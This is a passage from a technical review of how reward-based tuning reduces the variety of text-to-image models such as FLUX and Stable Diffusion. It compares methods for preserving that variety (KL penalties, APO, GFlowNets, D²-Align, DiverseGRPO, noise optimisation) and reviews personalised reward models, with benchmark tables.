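| Identity | Portraits that differ in age, ethnicity, gender and 40 features such as arched eyebrows | Average similarity between faces, where lower is more varied |
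| Style | Scenes in 27 styles of painting | Coverage of the range found in real paintings |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one type | How little the objects' positions overlap between images for the same prompt |
| Tone | Scenes with 18 descriptions of saturation, contrast or brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of those three properties |

To compute the style score, a program matches each generated image to the painting with the most similar style in a large WikiArt collection. It counts the different paintings matched and estimates how many would be matched with unlimited images. The score is that estimate divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean that the generator covers as much of the collection as those real paintings do.

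The team tuned FLUX.1 dev with existing methods, once with HPSv2.1 as the reward and again with HPSv2.1 plus a CLIP-based reward for matching the prompt. They ran SRPO, another tuning method, for its recommended 20 steps instead of the 300 used for the two GRPO methods.

| Model | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
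| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| DanceGRPO with CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO with CLIP | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, Flow-GRPO raised the preference score from 0.310 to 0.367, but style coverage fell by three quarters, from 0.179 to 0.044, and the tone score fell from 0.408 to 0.168. Even before tuning, the model's style coverage was less than a fifth that of real paintings.

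In the same paper, 20 people chose which of five models best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetitive images. They judged 20 groups of images for each dimension. On tone, the untuned model received 26.7% of the votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. On style, the untuned model received 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. An equal split would give each model 20%. The votes confirm the direction of the automatic results but not the size of the differences, because a model that came second in every group would receive no votes. The question also combines variety with how well the images follow the prompt.

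### Testing the benchmark

DivGenBench measures how widely images vary across prompts in identity, style and tone, without checking which image belongs to which prompt. Shuffling the tone images among their prompts, so that requests for dim light got neon pictures, wouldn't change the score. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions, but a low score is stronger evidence of failure, because a model that gives every picture nearly the same brightness can't satisfy requests for both dark and bright ones.

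The layout measure is the exception because it compares images made for the same prompt, which captures one part of within-prompt diversity. However, it also counts some errors as diversity. If two images show three boats in identical positions, their layout similarity is 1. If the second image has an extra boat that wasn't in the prompt, the similarity drops to 0.75, and the model appears more varied.

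Some of the loss in range probably comes from a general decline in following prompts. Flow-GRPO's score on GenEval, the test of object counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.663 to 0.517 in the same run. A model that has become worse at drawing two requested objects may well have become worse at Cubism for the same reason. With the added CLIP reward, which addresses this decline directly, Flow-GRPO's losses were much smaller. Style coverage recovered to 0.133 and the tone score to 0.316, and faces were about as varied as before tuning.

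The version with CLIP also gained less on HPSv2.1, 0.033 instead of 0.057, so weaker optimisation of that score could explain part of the recovery. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gain was 58% as large as without CLIP, while the loss in style coverage was only 34% as large and the loss in tone 38%. The CLIP reward also didn't help in every case, since DanceGRPO's style coverage fell further with it, from 0.130 to 0.108.

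The settings may also exaggerate the damage. The paper proposes its own method, and its results for competing methods come from its own runs, with Flow-GRPO settings taken from a run that used PickScore as the reward. Adjusting those settings for HPSv2.1, or stopping training earlier, might have reduced the loss of variety. But a separate group, Chen and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Versions tuned on a reward scored higher on human preference models but produced more uniform styles, as measured by OneIG-Bench's stylisation score. Chen and colleagues were also arguing for an alternative, in their case photographs, but they used neither FLUX nor DivGenBench.

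### Other causes of low variety

A model can produce nearly identical images without any preference optimisation. *It's Never Too Late* studied distilled models, which make an image in one or a few steps instead of dozens. On GenEval prompts, sets of four images had an average Vendi Score of 2.00 for SDXL-Turbo and 2.01 for FLUX.1 schnell. Four images would score about 2 if every pair had a similarity of 0.75.

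SDXL-Turbo's developers distilled it with an adversarial method that uses no preference pairs, so preference tuning can't be the only cause of low variety. The paper doesn't measure the slower models the distilled ones came from, so its results don't show how much variety distillation removed and how much was already missing.

The prompt and the starting noise also affect variety. With detailed prompts averaging 67 words, the Vendi Score for FLUX.1 schnell fell to 1.79. Some of that drop is desirable, since a prompt that specifies the cottage, the lake and the leaf colour leaves less to vary. Slightly strengthening the low frequencies in the starting noise increased variety, raising the average DreamSim distance from 0.31 to 0.36 with the same weights and the same short prompts.

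A reward can also narrow a model's output without changing the model's weights. Feynman–Kac (FK) steering generates several candidate images at once. At intermediate steps, it predicts the finished images, scores them with a reward model, and replaces low-scoring candidates with copies of high-scoring ones. Zhai and colleagues prove that as the weight on the reward grows, this step tends to leave only copies of the best candidate. In one example they show, FK steering returned four nearly identical pictures for a prompt about two colliding viruses.

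FK steering targets a distribution of the same form as the optimum of preference optimisation, with the reward weight in place of 1/β. A company that measures only its tuned weights would miss any loss of variety caused by its sampler. In an outside comparison of two products, a difference in variety could come from the tuning, the distillation, the sampler or a hidden step that rewrites prompts.

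### Evidence that tuning can raise variety

Among the five models Albuquerque and colleagues tested, newer ones produced more varied images than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if every advance in preference optimisation reduced variety. Imagen 3 and FLUX 1.1 were each better than, or statistically level with, every other model, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 beat none. The result shows that developers can improve variety in everyday attributes from one generation to the next, but not that tuning helped, because the models differ in much more than their tuning.

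DivGenBench provides more direct evidence. SRPO with HPSv2.1 produced more varied faces, styles and layouts than untuned FLUX.1 dev, but less varied tones. The method proposed in the DivGenBench paper beat the untuned model on all four dimensions. However, SRPO's HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.310 to 0.296, so its result doesn't show whether it could have kept the same variety while raising that score as far as Flow-GRPO did.

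The best-known contrary claim comes from Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with rewards covering millions of prompts and reported that people preferred the new images 80.3% of the time and that the samples were more diverse. The gain in diversity was in skin tone, and it came from a reward written for that purpose. For each prompt the model made 16 images of people, and a classifier sorted them into four skin tones. The reward was higher the closer the four groups came to equal size. The corresponding measure of imbalance is

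imbalance = √(Σ (share of each tone − 0.25)²)

This is 0 for an equal split and 0.87 if everyone has the same tone. The team trained separate models on single rewards, and one model on three rewards together, the third being for showing the requested objects:

| Training reward | ImageReward score | Skin tone imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Skin tone only | 0.093 | 0.479 |
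| All three | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Tuning on human preference alone made skin tones less even, which agrees with the rest of the evidence. Skin tones became more even only when the reward depended on a whole group of images, as expected from Passaro and colleagues' argument about single-image scores. This result covers only skin tone, and a model could balance skin tones perfectly while drawing every dentist in the same pose and light. But the combined model kept most of the gains in both ImageReward and balance, whereas training on skin tone alone lowered the ImageReward score well below the original model's.

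## Training and sampling methods that preserve variety

In the skin tone experiment, variety survived because the reward depended on a whole group of images. Developers can also limit how far training moves the model, change the distribution it aims for, change how each image is scored, or change only how the finished model generates images. Less tuning always keeps more variety, so a method is worthwhile only if it keeps more variety than other methods at a similar preference score.

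### Limiting how far the model moves

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. For Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues tuned its weight β by hand so that the divergence from the reference model stayed small and nearly constant during training. They report that a suitable β reaches the same reward as training without the penalty and preserves image quality, but takes longer. With their noise schedule, the charge for one denoising step simplifies to

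penalty = C · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

Here v_θ and v_ref are the velocities that the tuned and reference models predict from the same noisy image, and C is a constant. The factor (1 − t)/t is 0.11 at t = 0.9, near the start of generation, and 9 at t = 0.1, near the end. The same change in velocity is therefore penalized 81 times as heavily when the model is refining details as when it is forming the layout.

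Early stopping takes less compute than the penalty and has no coefficient to tune. In the idealised model of competing styles, the two methods are equivalent, and stopping after ten units of training gives the same shares as β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that they aren't equivalent in practice. One likely reason is that real training also changes features that the reward doesn't measure. The penalty discourages those side effects from the first step, whereas early stopping only limits how long they build up. A developer who stops early also has to measure variety during training, because the reward doesn't show when to stop.

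Other tests partly support the penalty. *AR-GRPO* (2025), which tunes a generator that builds an image piece by piece instead of denoising it, found that the penalty kept a better balance between quality and diversity. *iADD* (2026) compared methods by their diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and their reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. The penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but the paper's own method did better without it.

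*GARDO* (2025) explains that the penalty slows learning because it keeps the model close to a reference model that is usually far from the best possible one. GARDO applies the penalty selectively, to images whose reward scores are uncertain, so the model can move further from the reference when scores are reliable.

### APO: different penalties in different directions

Anisotropic Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization (APO) changes how DPO measures movement. Standard DPO uses the ordinary squared error, which treats every direction alike. But natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible pixel arrays. Moving along that region turns one plausible picture into another, such as a fox facing left into a fox facing right, while moving off it produces artefacts. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that DPO restricts movement along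 the region too much and movement off it too little.

APO finds the risky directions by checking how sharply the reference model's noise prediction changes when the noisy image changes slightly. It replaces the squared size of a prediction error δ with

R(δ) = ‖δ‖² + λ · ‖Jᵀδ‖² = Σ (1 + λσ_i²) · (u_i · δ)²

J is the matrix of those sensitivities, u_i is one direction of error, and σ_i is the sensitivity in that direction. Most of the sensitivities measured in the paper were between 1 and 10, which gives weights from 1.8 to 81 when λ = 0.8. Sensitivity drops sharply after about 12,000 of the 16,384 directions, so the model can move more freely in the remaining quarter.

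The same weights apply to the losing image, so making that image worse in a sensitive direction lowers the training loss faster than under DPO. The restraint on such changes is indirect, because a small change already opens a wide margin between the winning and losing images, after which further change lowers the loss very little.

Calculating J in full would take far too much computation, so APO estimates ‖Jᵀδ‖² instead. It adds a tiny amount of random noise to the noisy image, runs the frozen reference model again, and computes the estimate from the change in the model's prediction. One such probe per image was enough, since using four raised the ImageReward score only from 0.6887 to 0.6896.

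The paper tracked two measures of diversity during training on Pick-a-Pic: the average LPIPS distance between images made for the same prompt, and the spread of the images' DINO features. Both stayed higher under APO than under DPO throughout training, and the gaps widened over time. APO also raised PickScore more than DPO did, so its greater diversity didn't come from weaker tuning. On HPDv2's test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 22.01 with APO, 21.55 with DPO and 21.04 untuned.

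Another check used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs and rises when the images become less realistic or less varied. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, APO lowered FID from about 20 to 16.65, while DPO and three other methods generally raised it. Forty people who judged images from Stable Diffusion XL preferred APO's for realism in 78% of comparisons.

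APO took 113 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 206 for DPO, because it needed 900 steps instead of about 2,000. Peak memory rose by about 5%. APO's coefficients still need careful tuning, since raising λ from 0.8 to 1.0 cut the ImageReward score from 0.69 to 0.57. APO also protects variety less at high noise levels, where the sensitivities become nearly equal and it reduces to ordinary DPO. Sampling starts at these noise levels, and its early steps settle much of an image's layout, so APO probably protects variety in pose and detail better than variety in composition.

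### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward, instead of searching for the output with the highest reward. *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) describes this as a flow that spreads from a starting point through intermediate states to the finished outputs. Inflow equals outflow at every intermediate state, and the flow that reaches an output equals its reward. The network therefore learns to produce two outputs with equal rewards equally often, instead of producing only one of them.

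If the scores in the four-style example were used directly as rewards, the sunlit photograph would make up 40% of the output, the oil painting 32%, the charcoal sketch 20% and the flat poster 8%. This split is much more even than the one ordinary preference optimisation produces with a weak penalty. But the shares depend heavily on how a developer converts scores into rewards.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, adapted the idea to Stable Diffusion. To stop the tuned model from forgetting what natural images look like, their method, Nabla-GFlowNet, aims for

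π(x) ∝ R(x)^b · π_ref(x)

They treat the outputs of reward models such as HPSv2 as log R, so R(x)^b equals exp(b · r(x)). The target is then the same as the optimum under a KL penalty, with b in place of 1/β. At b = 10, the flat poster's share is again 0.03%. Sampling in proportion to reward keeps every style in principle, but a developer who wants a high average score will choose a large b and lose most of them.

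The practical advantage comes from how the method trains. For each denoising step from a noisy image x to a slightly cleaner one x′, it minimises

loss = ‖∇ log(π_θ(x′|x) / π_ref(x′|x)) − ∇ log F(x′)‖²

The gradients are with respect to x′. The first term measures how tuning has changed the step, and the second is the change the reward requires. F is the flow through x′ relative to the reference model's, and a second network helps to estimate its gradient. When the two terms match, the loss is zero and training stops pushing images towards higher scores. ReFL keeps pushing for as long as the reward's gradient is nonzero. The paper reports more diverse samples than earlier gradient-based methods produced, with rewards that included an aesthetic score and HPSv2. The method needs a differentiable reward and extra memory for the second network.

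*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses GFlowNets to rewrite prompts, leaving the image model unchanged. It notes that sampling in proportion to the reward is especially useful when the reward is inaccurate. If the reward is too high for one kind of picture, a model that maximises it will produce little else, while a model that samples in proportion to it will also produce pictures with slightly lower rewards that people may like better.

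### Correcting the reward

All the methods so far accept the reward model's ranking of images. Directional Decoupling Alignment, or D²-Align, tries to remove the reward model's bias before tuning the generator. It comes from *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. The reward model, HPSv2.1, scores an image by the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's vector, e. D²-Align learns one further vector, b, that shifts the prompt's vector in both directions:

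e₊ = normalise(e + b)

e₋ = normalise(e − b)

ẽ = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

corrected score = cosine(image vector, ẽ)

With the paper's setting of ω = 1.5 and a small b, ẽ is roughly e + 2b. The corrected score therefore measures how well the image matches the prompt with a fixed addition, much as if someone had added the same word to every prompt.

Training has two stages. The first trains only b for 3,000 steps, using images from the frozen generator. The second freezes b and trains the generator for 20 steps to raise the corrected score.

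The first stage's loss is the negative of the corrected score, so training looks for the b that makes the frozen generator's images score as high as possible. In the example that motivated the method, the correction instead lowered an inflated score by adding "realistic" to the prompt. The paper describes the learned vector as suppressing such inflation, but the loss includes no information about which images people find too glossy.

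A different explanation fits the equations better. All prompts share the same b, so b can capture only what the untuned model's images have in common, and it should point towards their typical look. The second stage then rewards an image partly for keeping that look, so an image that drifts towards heavy gloss loses some of its advantage. If so, b works much like a KL penalty measured in the reward model's own features, and it would preserve any biases the untuned model already had. A direct test would be to check whether the corrected score matches people's judgements on pairs of glossy and plain images more often than the original score does.

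Whatever the reason, the results on DivGenBench are good. The last row shows DanceGRPO with its reward corrected by the learned vector and its other settings unchanged.

| Model | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
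| D²-Align with CLIP reward | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's vector | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

D²-Align improved on the untuned model in every column, although the gain in tone, from 0.408 to 0.412, is tiny. In a separate study with 100 prompts, 20 people chose the best image from five models. They picked D²-Align's 48.2% of the time overall, so its variety didn't make its images less appealing.

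The variety can't all be attributed to the vector, because the generator was trained for far fewer steps than under the GRPO methods. SRPO's training was just as short, and it reached a style coverage of 0.234 without the vector. The DanceGRPO experiment is a better test because only the reward changed. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and tone from 0.259 to 0.437, but the gain in HPSv2.1 score over the untuned model shrank from 0.051 to 0.009. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from weaker optimisation of the original score, as it would with a larger KL penalty.

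The method also takes more compute than the 20 generator steps suggest, because each of the 3,000 earlier steps generates an image. A team can reuse the vector with another training method, as the DanceGRPO experiment shows, but would need a new vector for a different reward model.

### Rewarding differences within a group

Even a perfectly corrected score rates one image at a time, so it gives no credit for variety. DiverseGRPO adds that credit. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues measure the DreamSim distance between every pair of images in the group and use a clustering algorithm to sort the images into sets that look alike. An image's reward is then

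reward = quality + 0.7 · √(N / n)

where N is the number of images in the group and n is the number in the image's own cluster. In the earlier group of three sunlit foxes and one charcoal fox, the bonus raises each sunlit fox from 0.90 to 1.71 and the charcoal fox from 0.85 to 2.25. The charcoal fox's advantage changes from −1.73 to 1.73, so training now favours the drawing.

The bonus also stops a style from dying out, because it grows as the style becomes rarer. Suppose a prompt allows two styles, a sunlit photograph that scores 1.0 and a flat poster that scores 0.2. If p is the poster's share, the two shares stop changing when

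1.0 + 0.7 · √(1/(1 − p)) = 0.2 + 0.7 · √(1/p)

The solution is p ≈ 0.20. Starting from equal shares, the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would leave the poster with a 0.03% share. This assumes that groups contain the two styles in proportion to their shares. A style that never appears in a group earns no bonus, so the method must be applied before the style becomes too rare.

DiverseGRPO also shifts the penalty for departing from the reference model to the early denoising steps. It replaces the KL penalty with half the squared distance between the tuned and reference models' predicted next images. The KL penalty divides this distance by the noise variance, which makes it weak in the early steps, so the new penalty drops the division. It applies only to the first four steps, out of ten when training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and six when training FLUX.1 dev.

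| Generator and reward | DreamSim distance, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim distance, DiverseGRPO | ImageReward score, Flow-GRPO | ImageReward score, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| FLUX.1 dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 1.30 | 1.32 |

DiverseGRPO raised diversity by 14% to 19% with no loss of quality by the automatic scores. The reward uses DreamSim, the same distance that measured diversity, so the gain could be overstated. However, the images also stayed closer to the untuned model's by three other measures. The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so the table doesn't show how much better DiverseGRPO is than that standard remedy. The choice of reward model also mattered. Plain Flow-GRPO with HPSv3 produced more varied images than DiverseGRPO with PickScore,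 although the two rewards may have differed in how strongly they changed the model.

The main risk is that the bonus can reward mistakes. In a group of four, a fox with five legs that forms its own cluster earns 0.59 more than three similar normal foxes do. Training would favour it unless the reward model scored it at least that much lower. The quality scores suggest this problem was uncommon in the experiments, but reward models often fail to penalise such faults.

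### Krea 2's prompt expander

Krea rewards differences in another part of its system, the prompt expander, which is a language model that turns a short prompt into the kind of long, detailed caption the image model was trained on. Lee and colleagues first trained the expander on pairs of short and long captions, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for image quality and faithfulness to the request. They warn that an expander trained this way can settle into one safe, high-scoring style.

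To prevent this, Krea added a reward for visual differences among the images in a group, measured with DINOv3, a newer version of the DINOv2 network. Krea also tried lowering the reward's weight during training, but the images quickly became less varied once the weight was too small, so the reward stayed active throughout. The report gives no figures, but the collapse agrees with the theory. The diversity reward offsets the pressure towards high-scoring styles without removing it, so the narrowing resumes when the reward becomes too weak.

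A prompt expander can make up for a lack of within-prompt diversity in the image model. If it turns "a fox in the snow" into four captions, for a charcoal sketch, a night photograph, a woodcut and a child's painting, the user gets four different pictures even if the image model draws each caption in only one way. This works only if the image model has kept its across-prompt diversity, because a model that gives every caption the same glossy finish will give it to the expanded captions too.

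### Optimising the starting noise

A user of a finished model may have no say in how it was trained. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington and colleagues leave the model and the prompt alone and change only the random noise from which each picture starts. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Generate a set of images, usually four, from random noise.
2. Score the images' quality with a reward model, and score the set's diversity from the distances between the images' features.
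3. Trace the gradient of both scores back through the frozen generator to the starting noise, and adjust the noise.
4. Generate the images again, and stop when diversity reaches a target or the time runs out.

The loss also keeps the norm of each noise array close to that of typical random noise, because the generator was trained only on noise with roughly that norm. With FLUX.1 schnell, if an image's HPSv2 score falls too low, the method returns to the last noise that gave an acceptable score.

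The paper compares this with ordinary sampling and with a search that starts from 64 candidates and selects a varied set of four:

| Generator | Method | Vendi Score, out of 4 | DreamSim distance | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Ordinary sampling | 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Search | 2.77 | 0.336 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Optimised noise | 4.00 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Ordinary sampling | 2.01 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
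| FLUX.1 schnell | Search | 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Optimised noise | 2.75 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

The perfect Vendi Score for SDXL-Turbo is limited evidence of variety, because the method optimised a closely related measure based on the same features. DreamSim distance, which the method didn't optimise, is better evidence, and it rose by 74% on SDXL-Turbo and 45% on FLUX.1 schnell. Quality improved slightly on SDXL-Turbo and fell slightly on FLUX.1 schnell. The method also raised the Vendi Score for FLUX.1 schnell from 1.79 to 2.32 on long, detailed prompts.

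These results show that a model can still contain considerable variety that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. The experiments used distilled models and didn't compare versions before and after preference tuning, so they leave open how much of this variety survives heavy preference optimisation.

The method requires extra computation for every request. One iteration on an A100 GPU takes 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo and 1.09 seconds for FLUX.1 schnell. The experiments in the table allowed up to 150 iterations for SDXL-Turbo and 80 for FLUX.1 schnell, so generating four images could take up to 52 and 87 seconds, respectively. A smaller improvement takes much less time. Starting from noise with stronger low frequencies, SDXL-Turbo needed only six iterations, or about two seconds, to produce more diverse images than the 64-candidate search, which took 11 seconds. Both generators make an image in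 very few steps. For a 40-step model, each iteration would have to compute the gradient through 40 passes of the network, unless the method used an approximation.

*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) also works on a finished model, but it steers the model's internal features during denoising. It attributes low variety to these features becoming too similar. In its tests, steering them gave more diverse images than three other sampling methods, with competitive quality. The method compares the images in a batch with one another, so it doesn't suit services that generate images one at a time. Harrington and colleagues' method can avoid this limit by optimising each new image to differ from the earlier ones.

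### What each method needs

No study has run all these methods on the same generator with the same reward, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. Their requirements are easier to compare:

| Method | What a team has to choose or supply | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The weight β | Longer training |
| Early stopping | A measure of variety to decide when to stop | Regular checks during training |
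| APO | The weights λ and β | An extra pass of the reference model per image, offset by fewer steps |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | The exponent b and a differentiable reward | A second network during training |
| D²-Align | The scale ω and a reward model that compares image and text vectors | 3,000 steps to learn the vector |
| DiverseGRPO | A distance measure, the weight of the bonus and the number of protected steps | Measuring and clustering every group |
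| Krea 2's diversity reward | A distance measure and a weight that stays high enough | Generating groups of images to train the expander |
| Noise optimisation | A distance measure, a quality score and stopping thresholds | Seconds to more than a minute for each set of images |

APO is the easiest method to recommend to a team that already uses DPO, since it uses the same preference pairs and takes less time to train. For GRPO, a group-level bonus addresses the cause of the narrowing more directly than a KL penalty because it rewards rare styles. A team that can't retrain its model can use noise optimisation or a prompt expander. The methods act at different points, so a team could also combine them, for example by training with a group-level bonus and then using a prompt expander.

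### Tastes missing from the labels

Suppose some users like flat, grey posters, but none of the raters did. A KL penalty or a GFlowNet can keep such posters available if the reference model already makes them, because both methods multiply the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score. Neither can add a style that the reference model almost never produces, unless the score strongly favours it. GARDO is designed to explore high-reward images that the reference model may lack, but its rewards still come from a model trained on the same raters' judgements.

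D²-Align's style coverage rose above the untuned model's on a benchmark whose prompts name each style. FLUX must already have learned something about those styles to draw them at all, and tuning made it better at producing the styles named in the prompts. This is useful for range across prompts, but it doesn't show that tuning recovered a missing preference, because the benchmark doesn't measure which styles people want when a prompt leaves the choice open.

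Rewarding a model for generating images that differ from each other can bring back a neglected style even if no rater chose it. However, this replaces the raters' taste with a measure of how different two images look, which does not account for whether anyone would want either of them. A badly blurred photograph may earn as much reward as a grey poster for differing from a picture of a sunlit fox. The measure may also miss differences that matter to a specialist, such as the spacing of letters on a poster.

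Adding a quality score filters out the blurred photograph, but it can bring back the original problem. If HPSv2 gives grey posters low scores, noise optimisation with an HPSv2 threshold will reject them, just as preference optimisation did. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method that trains on a diversity reward alone. This avoids the quality score but needs a set of unbiased images for comparison, and choosing those images requires a judgement about which tastes to include.

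## Collecting feedback on individual taste and on variety

Deciding which tastes to include is easier when each label shows whose taste it reflects. Preference datasets record which image won but often not who chose it, and raters almost never say which images look different from one another. A team can collect both rater identifiers and similarity judgements. The identifiers let a reward model learn separate tastes instead of averaging conflicting ones into a single score, and the similarity judgements let people define what counts as variety.

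### A few weights for each person

*Personalize at Test Time* describes PAT, a method from October 2026 that gives each person a separate score without training a separate network for each. One network, shared by all users, gives an image 50 scores s(c, x), which summarise visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. The score for user u is a weighted sum of them:

r_u(c, x) = λ_u · s(c, x)

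Only the 50 weights in λ_u belong to the user. PAT fits them to that user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions, saturated colour and visible brushwork. Image A, a sunlit render of a fox, scores 1.4 for colour and 0.3 for brushwork. Image B, a watercolour, scores 0.4 and 1.5.

| User | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
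|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 71% |
| Ben | 0.4 and 1.5 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 20% |
| Average of the two | 0.95 and 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 44% |

The average weights put the watercolour first for both users, which matches Ana's choice only 29% of the time. Suppose a new user starts with the average weights and picks A. Training then raises the weight on colour and lowers the weight on brushwork, because one choice can't show which mattered. A second pair that differs only in colour would help separate them. With 50 weights, a few dozen choices can't settle many of these ambiguities, so PAT represents each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation and penalises large deviations.

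The 50 dimensions come from a list of about 512 visual attributes. A vision-language model marked which attributes appear in each of 50,000 images, and a second network compressed the marks to 50 numbers. The scoring network then learned from about 36,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. In each dimension, it had to rank images by that dimension's attributes and also rank the image people preferred above the other. The second requirement pulls all 50 dimensions towards general appeal, so they aren't neutral descriptions of an image.

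The test used the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most pairs and held out 50 pairs from each:

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone, fixed scoring network | 65.9% |
| Same weights for everyone, scoring network trained further on users' pairs | 69.5% |
| Personal weights, fixed scoring network | 74.7% |
| Personal weights, scoring network trained further (PAT) | 77.1% |

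Personal weights add nearly eight points to the second row. Users with only 31 to 60 training pairs gained about as much, from 69.3% to 77.1%. Raising the number of dimensions to 80 or 100 made no real difference.

An eight-point advantage is large for this kind of data. Part of it may be due to repeated images, since a winning image in Pick-a-Pic stays on the screen and can appear in several of one user's pairs. If some of those pairs are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can do well by learning about that image instead of the user's taste. The paper describes holding out pairs, but it doesn't describe any step to prevent the two sets from sharing images or prompts.

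PAT also steers an image generator by adjusting the starting noise to raise the personal score. GPT-5.5 judged the resulting images on behalf of the users, who never saw them, after writing a profile of each user's taste from ten of that user's choices. It chose the steered images over ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons, while general scores such as PickScore hardly changed.

### Working out a person's criteria from examples

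*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduces PIGReward, a reward model that needs no fitting for a new user. It uses two copies of a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The first explains the user's choices in a few past image pairs. The second uses those explanations to name the criteria this user seems to apply, scores two new images on each criterion, and adds up each image's scores. The criteria might be realism and natural light for one user, and humour and storytelling for another.

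To train the first copy, the team had it explain why each image in a Pick-a-Pic pair might have won, then used DPO to favour the explanations for the real winner. The second copy learned from about 4,000 worked evaluations by GPT-4o. However, an explanation can sound convincing and lead to the right prediction but still give the wrong reason.

PIGReward predicted 63.8% of choices on Pick-a-Pic, compared with 61.5% for the same base model given the same kind of reference pairs but none of the extra training. On PIGBench, the team's own benchmark, PIGReward's accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 67.9% for the best model given no information about the user. PIGBench has 75 users, each of whom ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four images. Its prompts are deliberately vague and the four images differ in style and content, so individual taste can affect choices more than in most Pick-a-Pic pairs. Most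 of the reported percentages match multiples of 1/53, and 84.9% is 45 out of 53, so the test may have had only 53 comparisons. If so, the result is uncertain by about ten points either way.

*Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) also found a modest gain from knowing the user on Pick-a-Pic. With eight reference examples per user, its model predicted users' preferences with 61.7% accuracy, four points higher than a shared score trained on the same data. Ten human experts saw the reference images and guessed which of two new images the user had preferred, and they were right 57.6% of the time. It is therefore hard to know how much to trust any judge, human or model, that decides for a user whether an image suits them, including the judge behind PAT's 63.0%.

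### PAMELA and the pairs people disagree on

In Pick-a-Pic, users mostly judge images made from their own prompts, so two people seldom judge the same pair. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* describes PAMELA, a dataset from April 2026 in which 15 people rated each image. Its 5,077 images, 1,977 imitating art and 3,100 imitating photography, come from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. The team chose subjects where taste matters, such as fashion, design and cinematic shots. About 200 people rated the images one at a time on a slider from bad to excellent, and about 70,000 ratings remained after cleaning.

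The accompanying reward model takes as input the image, its prompt, a description of the image, the rater's age and other background information, and a set of numbers learned for each known rater. For a new rater, who has no learned numbers, the model averages the features of 15 images the person has rated, giving more weight to the ones they liked. It then finds the five known raters with the most similar averages and blends their numbers.

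Across all pairs, this model predicted new users' preferences correctly 66.3% of the time, only two percentage points more than HPSv3, which scores images the same way for every user. On pairs where raters disagreed, which are a harder test, it was right 61.44% of the time for known raters and 55.23% for new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

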